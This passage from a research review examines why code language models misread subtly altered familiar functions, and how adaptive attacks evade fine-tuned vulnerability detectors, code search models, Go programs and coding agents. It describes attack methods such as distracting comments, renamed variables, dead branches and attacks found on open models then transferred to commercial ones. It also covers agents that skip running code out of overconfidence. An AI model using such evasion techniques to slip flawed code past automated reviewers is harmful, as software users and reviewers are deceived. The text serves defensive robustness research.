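Training on traces raised the score for predicting outputs by 29.3 points but made no difference to fixing software. On CruxEval-O, the full-sized model scored 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language, 87.7% when it wrote out a complete trace, and only 58.1% when it had to predict the return value in one step in the same trace format. Much of what it had learned was evidently a way of working through code, which helps only if the model uses it.

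These scores don't show that traces reduce abstraction bias, because in ordinary functions the familiar behaviour and the real trace agree. Neither CruxEval-O nor any test in the main results of *CWM* pairs familiar functions with altered ones.

The agent sessions came closer to such edits. In 45% of the 3 million sessions, a program first damaged a working function, for instance by swapping two variables or replacing an operator, and confirmed that the function's tests then failed. An agent had to find and repair the damage, and the Code World Model was trained on records of these attempts. But the agent was told that something was broken, and the goal, as with ProCURE, was to produce code that does what its author intended rather than predict what the damaged function returns. A model could even find the fault by comparing the code with a version it had memorized.

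Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, studied where simulated execution fails. In his tests, the Code World Model answered 85.0% of CruxEval-O correctly, and strings accounted for 73% of its wrong answers although they made up only 46% of the outputs. He then tested chains of simple functions, each applied to the result of the last. With five functions in a chain, the model got only 25% of strings right, but made no errors on other types of data, such as numbers and lists.

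Rahmani attributes this to how the model divides text into tokens. The same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbours, so the model may fail to find a short string inside a longer one, or may find one that isn't there. In one example, it wrongly found a capital B with a space on each side in a string where the B was followed by an "a".

The vowel test depends on the same kind of search, and its trace has just one relevant line. The model has to decide in a single step whether 'u' is in the string, so a line-by-line trace doesn't help. Rahmani rewrote some of the failed programs, splitting complicated expressions into several simple ones and replacing some string operations with loops over single characters. Accuracy on CruxEval-O rose to 90.4%, but the longer traces sometimes exceeded the model's output limit.

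Long traces failed for a different reason. Rahmani gave the model programs that repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables, and its accuracy collapsed after more than 64 steps. Most errors began when the model wrote down the wrong next line of the program. When he supplied the correct line at each step, it still had 90% accuracy after 128 steps, so it could reliably work out what a line did.

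This matters for altered patterns because a model that miscopies the code traces the wrong program. If it writes the usual `range(1, n + 1)` where the function has `range(1, n)`, it can follow every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer, 6. Rahmani's results show that learning to simulate code step by step doesn't rule out such substitutions, but they don't show that memory causes them, because his programs weren't familiar functions.

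### Tests on altered familiar functions

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test of whether models read familiar functions that have been altered, in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*. They took common list functions, such as sorting and searching, and made one small change to each, such as `<` to `<=` or 1 to 0. They kept only edits that changed the output for the chosen input, and preferred those that left the set of executed lines much the same. They asked ten models, released between November 2023 and March 2025, to predict the outputs of both versions.

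The tests measured both accuracy and reversion, which is how often a model that sees an altered program P′ gives the output of the original program P. In that case f(P′) = o(P), where f is the model's answer and o is the program's real output. Measuring reversion separates mistakes that come from the familiar function from other mistakes. The older models were often wrong about altered list functions and often reverted, while the newest reasoning models almost never did either.

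Yang and colleagues also tested the models on list functions generated at random from a small programming language, which the models were unlikely to have seen before, and altered them in the same way. Bernstein and colleagues had no such comparison. Each model did about equally well on the original and altered versions of these functions and rarely reverted, but the older models did poorly on both. These older models therefore probably struggled with altered familiar functions partly because they were bad at tracing code, a skill that training on execution can improve. They often reverted on familiar functions while they lacked that skill, but the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped once they had it.

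Yang and colleagues did not train any models, and researchers who have trained models have not run this test. Rahmani describes CodeExecutor, a 2023 model that learned from line-by-line traces of automatically altered programs. This comes close to training on altered patterns, but the alterations were meant to produce a large variety of programs, not to correct a model's assumptions about familiar code. The experiments on patches tested models on unseen functions, but the models judged whether code was vulnerable instead of predicting what it returned, and the experiments did not leave whole kinds of edit out of training.

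No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on altered patterns and then tested it on both functions and kinds of edit absent from the training data. The claim that such training weakens abstraction bias in general therefore remains untested.

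## Trained models attacked anew

Even if fine-tuning on altered patterns reduced a model's errors on unseen ones, an attacker might still find others that fool it. Testing this requires an adaptive attack on the trained model. Researchers have run such attacks on code models, text classifiers and, most thoroughly, programs that play the board game Go.

### Why old attack examples prove little

Suppose a search finds 500 altered patterns that a model misreads. A developer fine-tunes the model on 250 of them, tests it on the rest, and sees the errors almost disappear. If the search mostly deleted characters from strings, the model may have learned only to check strings for missing characters. A new search would then use other changes, such as reversed comparisons.

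The developer in this example measured the trained model's errors on examples that a search had found against the original model. An attacker would run the search against the trained model instead. The two searches can find completely different examples, because the first targeted the original model's weaknesses, which the trained model may not share.

A sound test therefore starts by training the model and freezing it. Someone then searches for new failures under stated limits on the number of attempts, the computing time and access to the model's parameters. If the developer changes the model in response to the results, those results have become training data and the test needs another search. The developer reports the attack's success rate together with accuracy on unaltered code, because a detector that labels every function vulnerable would never miss a vulnerable one but would also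 flag all the safe ones.

A successful attack on a trained model proves that someone can break it within the test's budget, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks, which make a model break its rules, and prompt injections, which make it follow an outsider's instructions.

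For abstraction bias, the search would have to cover edits that change a familiar function's output, and the test would also have to include unaltered versions of the same functions. The experiments on meaning-preserving rewrites used edits prepared in advance, so they don't meet this standard even for that kind of edit.

### Fine-tuning on five kinds of edit

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) ran a renewed attack on a fine-tuned code model. Their edits place distracting text where it shouldn't affect what a C or C++ program does: in a variable name, a comment, an unused macro (a named shorthand), a block the compiler skips, or a branch that never runs. An attack succeeds if the model correctly labels a function vulnerable before the edit but labels it safe afterwards.

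They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on vulnerable functions with and without these edits, all labelled vulnerable, and on 500 safe functions. They then searched for new distracting texts to mislead the fine-tuned model and tested it on functions it had not seen in training. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Kind of edit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
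| Renamed variable | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Block that the compiler skips | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Branch that never runs | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| At least one of the five | 99.9% | 96.1% |

The training set included all five kinds, so the uneven results don't come from leaving some out. They may arise because comments, macros and skipped blocks have clear markers, so a model can learn to ignore whatever is inside them. Names and branches appear throughout the code that a detector has to read, so it can't ignore them all.

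Chance probably doesn't explain the 46-point rise in renaming's success rate after training. Before training, three searches with different starting conditions averaged a 31.1% success rate, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. However, each figure in the table comes from a single search.

The near-zero rates should be treated with more caution, because a direct search can miss attacks that exist. On the original Llama, distracting comments found by searching a different model succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those found by searching Llama itself. For macros, the rates were 96.3% and 65.5%. Sun and colleagues do not report testing the fine-tuned model with texts found by searching another model.

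Fine-tuning also lowered the share of vulnerable functions that the model detected without any attack, from 31.0% to 24.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming too ready to call code vulnerable, but that should have raised the share. They give no false-alarm rate for the fine-tuned model, so it could have become more reluctant to call code vulnerable or worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Multiplying the detection rate by the share of detections that withstood all five attacks gives the share of vulnerable functions that the model detected despite all five, which rose from 0.04% to just under 1%.

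Two defences that don't involve training also had limited success. One is to clean the input by stripping comments and compiler directives before the model sees the code. This reduced the success of three kinds of edit to zero but did not affect renaming or dead branches. On ordinary code, cleaning raised the number of vulnerabilities that Llama found from 1,552 to 1,685 out of 5,000, and its false-alarm rate from 16.8% to 18.0%. Sun and colleagues treat these changes as a sign of instability, since comments have no effect on whether code is safe. Cleaning would not help against an altered pattern, because the changed line is part of the running program.

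The other defence, randomised smoothing, makes five copies of the code with a few names changed at random and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. It lowered the success rate of renaming attacks found on the undefended models from 43.5% to 34.6% for Llama, from 85.4% to 82.7% for CodeAstra and from 16.3% to 14.6% for StarCoder2. A search for attacks that took the voting into account might have succeeded more often. Voting should help even less with abstraction bias, because models misread altered patterns under random names too.

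### Reused and renewed attacks on code search

*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same fine-tuned models with both reused and renewed attacks. A code search engine often turns the query and each piece of code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks the code by how similar its embedding is to the query's. The attack renames variables and functions in irrelevant code so that the code ranks higher for a chosen query.

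They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a 110-million-parameter model, in two ways. One version trained only on queries that each came with the right code and with attacked code as wrong answers. The other also trained on ordinary search data. The table gives search quality as the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right result, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the right result always comes first. The other columns show how much each attack raised the similarity between a query and irrelevant code, also multiplied by 100.

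| Training | Search quality | Attack found on the original CodeT5+ | Attack found on another model | Attack found on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 39.9 | 22.3 | n/a |
| Attacked examples only | 34.1 | −22.7 | −15.7 | 7.1 |
| Attacked and ordinary examples | 72.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

The mixed training cut the effect of the reused original attack by 90% and left search quality unchanged. A new attack on the fine-tuned model, however, had an effect only 13% smaller than the attack on the model before fine-tuning. The model had evidently learned to reject the sort of names used in the original attack, but other names still misled it.

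The version trained only on attacked examples held up much better, but it lost more than half its search quality. Its small rise of 7.1 is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning can change how widely a model's similarity scores are spread, and the same rise could matter more when scores lie close together. Wang and colleagues did not measure how far the renewed attack pushed the right results down the ranking, which would have shown how much the rise mattered.

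In both code experiments, the edits were meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so the model should have ignored them. Abstraction bias concerns edits that a model should notice, so these results can't be used to predict how well a model trained on altered patterns would resist a new search. They do show that training can greatly improve resistance to old attacks while barely improving resistance to new ones, at least in small models.

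### Repeated training against one blind spot in Go

Go offers a closer parallel in one respect, because the best-known attack on Go programs exploits a mistake that a careful look at the board would correct. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The attack makes KataGo misjudge groups that form a closed ring, so it lets the opponent surround such a group and detects the danger too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to beat several superhuman programs this way without a computer's help.

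KataGo's developer suggested that its network had learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Such a rule would resemble a code model's shortcut for familiar functions, since it works in nearly all ordinary games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. After each one, they froze the defended network and trained new attackers against it.

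The first defence was training on constructed positions. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the December 2023 network. One found another ring attack, and another got the program to needlessly give away two stones, which lost it the game. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training, but a further ring attack beat the May 2024 network.

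For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. With enough search, each defender usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. It also quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, but new attackers still beat the final defender.

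The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch to about the level of top human players.

The table shows how often new attackers won. A program gets stronger if it examines more positions before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman when it examines about 64. The last column compares the computing time spent training the attacker with that spent training the defended network, including the earlier networks each was built on.

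| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
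| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute used to attack the vision transformer looks high because that network had relatively little training and the attacker was built on an older one that had taken a lot of compute to train. Adapting the attacker took less compute than training the defended network. Even the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer when it examined 512 positions per move, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from the practice games, in which a program plays against itself and may never meet an opponent that builds rings.

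Nine rounds of training also made the program worse at ordinary Go. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defender when both examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength by devoting 18% of the training games to the attackers.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. They differed in the ring's size, its place on the board or the stones inside it. A human player would find them all equally easy to stop, since even an amateur can see that capturing the stones inside the ring is enough. The networks had thousands of examples in which this mattered, yet each learned a defence that worked against only some rings. A code model fine-tuned on missing letters might likewise learn to handle many particular strings without learning to read strings in general.

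### How far the game carries over

Go should be easier to defend than code in several ways. The rules limit what an attacker can do on each move, the result of a game is unambiguous, and the programs are far better than people at ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues also had a single, well-understood weakness to remove. But someone who alters code can choose among countless familiar functions and edits, and Bernstein and colleagues found new effective patterns throughout their search.

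But the attackers in Go had advantages that an attacker of a code model may lack. They trained over a huge number of games against a frozen copy of the program and could query its network while choosing their moves. They could also steer a game for many moves towards a position that the defender misjudged, whereas an altered pattern has to mislead a model as fixed text. A company that runs its own model can also limit how often outsiders submit code and block those who submit too many suspicious versions.

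The defenders also differ, because KataGo learns only from games, while a language model has learned a great deal about programming before anyone fine-tunes it. It can apply the meaning of Python's `in` to the nine-letter vowel test, even if it usually doesn't. Fine-tuning may only have to make it use this skill more often, whereas KataGo apparently had to learn a new way of judging groups. A developer can also generate altered functions and check their outputs with little computing, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them in the nine rounds of Go training.

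The Go results make it unsafe to assume that a weakness has gone just because people understand it, the training included many examples of it and the model now beats every known attack. But they don't show that fine-tuning must fail on abstraction bias.

### When a higher cost of attack is enough

Adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat. Before it, the original attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, after 2,223 days of training on a single graphics processor. The attacker from the final round needed 7,337 days in total and won 59%. The separately trained attacker needed only 1,401 days, but its win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512.

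Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, report more encouraging results for language models. They trained models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and attacked them by adding distracting text to each input. They used two open model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and adversarially trained versions with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text.

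On several tasks, five rounds of training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. The researchers searched for a new attack on the trained model for each input. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas the detector that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned found fewer vulnerabilities in unaltered code. The difference may come from the tasks, since a few added words rarely make it hard to tell whether an email is spam, while a vulnerability detector has to read names and branches.

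Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but each example took more computing. Without adversarial training, larger models were sometimes no harder to attack than smaller ones.

Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly the costs of attack and defence grow. Let D be the computing spent on adversarial training and A the computing an attacker needs for a success rate of 2%. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly:

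A ∝ Dˢ, with s < 1

If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much compute for training would only double the compute an attacker needed. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size the researchers studied. But larger models took more compute to attack for the same relative effort on defence. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. The researchers present this as a possibility, extrapolating from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters.

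Protection also depended on how closely a new attack resembled the one used in training. Models trained against a strong search method also resisted a weaker one. When the distracting text moved from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When it moved to the beginning, no model had reliable protection. An attacker who finds a kind of edit that the developer never considered may therefore avoid the added difficulty.

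Making attacks harder can still be enough in practice, because few attackers have unlimited time and many have easier targets. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt had a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts. If training cut the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts and would need roughly 30,000 to get back to 95%. A company that reviews outside contributions would probably notice 30,000 versions of the same function. It could also run tests or ask a person to check sensitive changes, so that the model wasn't the only check on an altered pattern.

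This reasoning fails if the attacker can search on another model. Sun and colleagues found distracting texts on an open model with 14 billion parameters and used them unchanged on commercial models. Of the vulnerabilities each model had previously detected, GPT-4o missed 87.0% and GPT-5-mini missed 44.0% after at least one of the five kinds of edit. The attacker needs to run such a search only once and can reuse the result on many functions, without alerting the company that runs the target model.

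Keeping a model's parameters private gives only partial protection. On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, variable names found on the smaller model succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for names found by searching the target itself. With all five kinds of edit available, however, texts found on another model hid 99.4% of the vulnerabilities the model had detected. Altered patterns probably transfer as well, since those chosen to mislead GPT-4o also misled Claude and Gemini. To make attacks harder, a developer would therefore need a trained model that resists patterns found on other models as well as those found by querying it directly.

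## Reasoning models and agents that can run code

A model that recognises familiar functions too readily could still avoid mistakes by checking its first interpretation of the code. Reasoning models can work through the code in writing before they answer. Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a terminal, can run the program and read its output. Neither check requires training on similar altered patterns, so in principle both could work on patterns that an attacker finds later.

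### Tracing the wrong function

Writing out steps lets a model carry out computations too long for a single pass through its layers. It also helps with altered patterns, because the model has to write down what each line does. For the altered prime function in the earlier experiments, a full trace ends with 11 − 1 = 10, and a model that has written out the subtraction is unlikely to ignore it.

But the model may skip the trace. In their conference slides, Bernstein and colleagues illustrate the bias with a model that recognises the prime function and treats the task as finding the fifth prime. It could correctly find 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and still give the wrong answer, because none of its steps include the subtraction. A model might also start a trace but write the usual line instead of the altered one, much as the Code World Model sometimes miscopied the next line in Rahmani's tests. More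 reasoning corrects these mistakes only if the model checks the code again.

Suppose that a model gives the familiar answer whenever it doesn't trace the code or traces the usual version instead. Its accuracy on altered patterns is then:

accuracy = q · a

Here q is the probability that the model starts a trace, and a is the probability that the trace follows the actual code and reaches the right result. A model with 30% accuracy might trace only 30% of functions, all correctly, or it might trace every function and get 70% of the traces wrong. A score for final answers can't distinguish these two cases, even though the first model needs training to trace more often and the second needs training to trace more faithfully.

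### Old patterns and new ones

Bernstein and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that people analysing large amounts of code would avoid reasoning models because they are slow and expensive. The first version of their paper, released on 24 August 2025, added only an exploratory test of three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models correctly read most of the patterns that had misled ordinary models. A small subset still misled them, but the paper doesn't give its size.

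Their one worked example comes from a function that raises a number to a power and can also reduce the result to a remainder. Before the main calculation, the function normally reduces the starting number, `base`, if the caller has supplied a divisor, `mod`. The altered version puts this step in a single expression:

```
# familiar version
if mod:
    base %= mod

# altered version
base %= mod if mod else base
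```

In Python, `base %= mod` replaces `base` with the remainder after dividing it by `mod`. If `base` is 7 and there is no `mod`, the familiar version leaves `base` at 7. The altered version sets it to 0, although it looks as though it should do the same as the familiar one. Python evaluates the divisor first, which is `mod` if there is one and otherwise `base` itself, so it divides 7 by 7 and gets a remainder of 0.

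With this pattern, the models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 13%. Gemini scored 20% and Claude scored 0%, so o3 scored about 19% if the average weights each model equally.

The models may have parsed the altered line incorrectly. In that case a trace wouldn't help, because the model would write 7 where the program has 0 and carry the mistake through every later step. But Bernstein and colleagues tried the same construction by hand in other functions, and it didn't mislead the models there. This suggests that the familiar function contributed to the error, although the search was informal and can't rule out a general difficulty with such expressions.

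According to the abstract of the conference version, the attack by Bernstein and colleagues works on reasoning models as well as ordinary ones. The first version's abstract doesn't include this claim. The slides report a new test in which reasoning models such as o3 also generated the patterns. The reasoning models tested were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and "Claude 4 ET", presumably a Claude 4 model with extended thinking. The table lists the results from the two versions separately.

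| Version and patterns | Models tested | Accuracy without the altered pattern | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, ten patterns found with GPT-4o | Ordinary | 89.1% | 16.7% |
| August 2025, one worked pattern | Reasoning | 100% | 13% |
| Conference slides, patterns found with reasoning models | Ordinary | 89.1% | 14.0% |
| Conference slides, patterns found with reasoning models | Reasoning | 97.8% | 29.0% |

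On the newer patterns, the reasoning models were right about twice as often as the ordinary ones, so the extra steps helped, but they were still wrong 71% of the time. Some of those errors may reflect how the patterns were chosen, since a search with o3 would favour patterns that o3 misreads. But even if o3 got every answer wrong, the other two models averaged at most 43.5% correct, assuming all three count equally. The patterns therefore misled models other than the one used to find them.

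The slides omit the control with an unedited familiar function. That control had lowered the ordinary models' scores by only 2.8 points, so the extra code alone probably doesn't explain a fall of 68.8 points. However, o3 may have chosen more complicated functions than GPT-4o did, and some of the errors could have occurred because those functions were harder to trace.

The difference between these results and those of Yang and colleagues may come from how each study chose its edits. In Yang and colleagues' study, the newest reasoning models almost never gave the familiar answer to altered list functions, but the researchers had not searched for edits that would mislead those models. Bernstein and colleagues did search, and found patterns that the models usually misread. Reasoning seems to weaken abstraction bias considerably when edits are not chosen to mislead the model, but it does not seem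 to make models adversarially robust.

It may still make an attack more expensive. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that evaluating one familiar function with GPT-4o cost about one cent. Since 81 to 88 attempts in 1,000 succeeded, a working pattern should have cost about 12 cents, although the paper's estimate is 2 to 5 cents. The slides don't include a price or success rate for the search with reasoning models. If each attempt cost ten times as much and succeeded a tenth as often, a pattern would cost around $12, which would hardly discourage a determined attacker who could reuse it.

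All three reasoning models date from 2025, so these scores don't show how current models would perform. As of February 2026, Promptfoo's *Familiar Pattern Analysis Hijack* (2026), an entry in a database of language model vulnerabilities, recorded no independent reproduction of the findings. A retest with the old patterns would be hard to interpret, because Bernstein and colleagues published them online and sent examples to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, and newer models may have learned those particular answers. A convincing retest would need to search for new patterns that mislead each new model.

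### When the explanation doesn't support the verdict

A model's written reasoning might reveal whether it skipped the trace or traced the wrong code. But in studies of vulnerability detection, correct verdicts often come with poor explanations. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) checked each stage of models' reasoning separately. Every model failed between 50% and 69% of the time at the stage where it had to reconcile its reasoning with its final verdict. The quality of the reasoning was unrelated to the accuracy of the verdicts.

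The audit also examined whether the models covered the relevant paths through a program. The functions where they missed relevant paths had 1.66 times as many loops as those without reasoning errors, and 1.52 times as many checks for missing values. This is a correlation, and complicated functions are harder to analyse for many reasons, but it suggests that a long explanation is least reliable as a substitute for a trace when the code has many paths. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen were better at following paths, while Gemma was better at tracking local changes of state, so a single score for "reasoning" would hide differences that matter for reading altered code.

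*Beyond True or False* (2026) found a similar problem, with 2,846 instances of flawed reasoning in a set of 4,560. Superficial changes to the code made such failures more common. The researchers defined 12 types of failure from the flawed reasoning in a sample of 400 that they had checked by hand, then had GPT-5 sort the larger set by type. The main problems were misunderstandings of the code and errors of logic, which fits the idea that models often have the relevant lines available but fail to work out their effects.

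A wrong verdict can also hide good reasoning. In some cases a model analysed the patch correctly but still called the function vulnerable after raising a different concern. A developer who looked only at the label would take this as evidence that the model had missed the patch.

Training on explanations doesn't remove these problems. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* found errors after such training, including misread control flow and explanations based on code or behaviour that is absent from the function. The second error would be particularly damaging when a familiar pattern has been altered, since an explanation of the usual function can sound convincing.

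None of these studies tested familiar patterns that had been altered. A model's judgments about vulnerabilities are also harder to score than its predictions of a program's output. When a model predicts output, developers can compare each step it writes with a recorded execution of the program, and could use reinforcement learning to reward the correct steps.

### Agents with a way to check

Coding agents can run a program instead of relying on their own traces of it. Bernstein and colleagues tested whether Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using GPT-5, do so in tests involving 50 popular GitHub repositories. Their slides report an attack success rate of up to 97%. The agents could run code, but the researchers write that confidence in the familiar pattern masked the need to check.

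The figure is given as "up to" 97%, so it is the highest result and not necessarily typical. It also can't come from one attempt at each of 50 repositories, since 97% of 50 is 48.5. The researchers must have used more than one attempt per repository or counted something else. The slides don't give an average or the agents' success rate with an unaltered familiar pattern.

They also don't report how often the agents ran any code. An agent may skip a check because it is confident about the function. But running a large project may require installing other software, setting up a database or supplying credentials, and an agent could decide against this even if it doubted the function. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could put a familiar function and an equally long unfamiliar one in the same repository and compare how often the agent runs each. If it ran the unfamiliar function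 much more often, that would support the idea that familiarity makes agents less likely to check code.

The result shows that access to a terminal is weak protection if the model decides when to use it. An agent with severe abstraction bias may never notice that it needs to test something, and its reasoning can help it plan a test only after it has noticed.

### What running the code can settle

Running the nine-letter vowel test on 'u' returns False, however often the ten-letter version appeared in a model's training data. An agent that reports this result bypasses its abstraction bias by using the program's output instead of its own prediction. But the bias remains, so the agent can make the same mistake as before if it later has to judge a similar function without running it.

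A mistake in Promptfoo's database shows how useful it can be to run code once. Promptfoo prints a function that finds the length of the longest stretch of text without a repeated character, and gives its output for "pwwkew" as 4. The printed code returns 3. When it reaches the last "w", at position 5, the previous "w" is at position 2, which is also where the current stretch begins. Because the code compares these two positions with `>=`, it moves the start past the earlier "w", leaving the three letters "kew". With `>`, the start would stay where it was, and the function would return 4 for "wkew".

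Bernstein and colleagues, who devised the example, correctly give its output as 3. But they describe `>=` as the error they introduced, when that operator makes the function work properly. A model that answers 4 is therefore not giving the standard algorithm's result, so the example is poor evidence of abstraction bias. Running both versions would have revealed the mix-up.

A small function like this one, whose input is already known, takes little effort to run, but a whole software project is harder. Bernstein and colleagues point out that an analyst needs a suitable environment, valid inputs and often extra code to reach the relevant part of the program. Incomplete code may not run, and running code from a stranger can be dangerous. A sandbox, which isolates the program from the rest of the computer, reduces the danger but takes work to set up and may lack a service the program needs.

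They argue that adding such checks to every decision would largely cancel a language model's advantages of speed and the ability to handle large amounts of code. This objection is weaker for small, self-contained functions. They define a familiar pattern as a deterministic function with a fixed input, so running it once gives its result. The objection is stronger if an altered pattern depends on several parts of a program, a variation they expect to be possible but did not test.

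Even when a function is easy to run, the agent has to choose informative inputs. Consider a leap-year function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year and omits the rule about centuries. In each 400-year cycle it gives the wrong answer for three years, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900. The chance that n randomly chosen years include at least one of the errors is:

1 − (1 − 3/400)ⁿ

For 100 years this is about 53%. An agent that deliberately tested 1900 would find the error in one run. But an agent that assumes the function is correct may test only the years that come to mind first. An attacker could also choose an alteration that affects far fewer inputs.

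The model can also build its assumption into the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a real flaw in an Android kernel driver, which is low-level software that controls a device. A negative number supplied by a user could become a positive limit and cause an overflow. A nearby check made the code look safe, and the warning was dismissed both in earlier filtering with a language model and in manual review. The vendor had already released a patch.

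In a more careful approach, the language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions under which an analysis tool examines the code. But if the model still misreads the nearby check as excluding negative numbers, its harness can exclude them too. The tool then correctly analyses the wrong inputs and finds nothing. The paper's system, EVIDENT, therefore checks the harness for such mistakes before the analysis starts. A system that executes code for a biased model needs a similar safeguard, because a successful run doesn't prove that the test was fair.

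Model-written tests can help even when the model's expectation is wrong. In the experiment by Haroon and colleagues, models often wrote tests that matched a program's original behaviour after an edit had changed it. Such a test fails when run against the edited program, which exposes the mismatch. The agent then has to find out whether the code or the test is wrong. If it just changes the code to match the familiar behaviour, it doesn't learn what the submitted program would have done, although a reviewer who sees the change could investigate.

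Symbolic execution represents an input with a symbol instead of a specific value and works out which conditions lead the program down each path. For the nine-letter vowel test, it could derive the exact set of characters that make the function return True. But a program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches can have 2³⁰ paths, or more than a billion. Bernstein and colleagues therefore consider the method too computationally demanding for many large programs, especially those that depend on outside services. Like running code on chosen inputs, it is most useful when someone has narrowed down what needs checking.

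### Learning to check when sure

An agent could learn to run code more often, but ordinary training may give it little reason to. Suppose that it earns 1 point for a correct answer and pays a cost c whenever it runs a function. Running always gives the right answer, while recalling the usual behaviour is wrong for a fraction r of functions. The average rewards are:

- Run every function: 1 − c.
- Recall every answer: 1 − r.

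Running a function raises the agent's average reward only if the penalty for a run, c, is smaller than the share of functions that are altered, r. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 point and each run deducts 0.05. If 0.1% of functions are altered, the agent averages 0.95 points by running everything and 0.999 by running nothing, so training for the highest reward would teach it not to check. If 20% of the training functions are altered, recalling every answer averages only 0.8 points, and running everything becomes the better policy.

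The developer could instead penalise serious mistakes more heavily. If missing an alteration loses the agent w points, running the code is worthwhile when c < r · w. With r still at 0.1%, a 100-point penalty for a miss justifies running the code if the penalty for doing so is below 0.1 points. An agent could learn to make routine predictions from memory and run any function that decides who may access a system. It would need to recognise which functions are important, but not which ones look suspicious.

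The numbers are invented, and a real agent could choose which code to run more selectively than this calculation allows. But running code only when the model is uncertain would miss altered patterns, because they work by making the model confidently wrong. On ordinary code, a model can be right 99.9% of the time when it reports 99.9% confidence, and still be wrong about nearly every function an attacker has chosen.

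Asking the same model several times might not reveal that the code has misled it either, since familiar-looking code can lead it to the same wrong answer each time. Bernstein and colleagues found that another kind of edit made models contradict themselves or describe both branches of a condition as if both would run. In those cases, disagreement between answers could prompt a check.

Something other than the model's doubt must therefore trigger the check. A company could require execution for code from unknown contributors and for functions that control access or handle payments. It could also run a random sample of familiar functions. If each altered function had an independent 10% chance of being selected, and every selected run exposed the change, an attacker who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of being caught at least once. Any single submission would still have a 90% chance of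 escaping, so random sampling is better at discouraging repeated attempts than at protecting one critical function.

Bernstein and colleagues did not train an agent to follow such a policy. A useful experiment would reward an agent for checking some familiar functions, then test whether it also checked others it had never seen altered. The experiment would also have to count unnecessary runs, because an agent that executed everything would look cautious even if it had learned nothing about when to check. If the agent still predicted the familiar result before each run, training would have taught it to run code without weakening its abstraction bias.

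### Finding bugs and resisting chosen ones

To find a subtle flaw in code that people have reviewed for years, a model must do more than recognise what the code was supposed to do. Such discoveries count against any claim that language models can't read familiar code closely. Fixing these flaws also makes the software safer, even if the model has other weaknesses.

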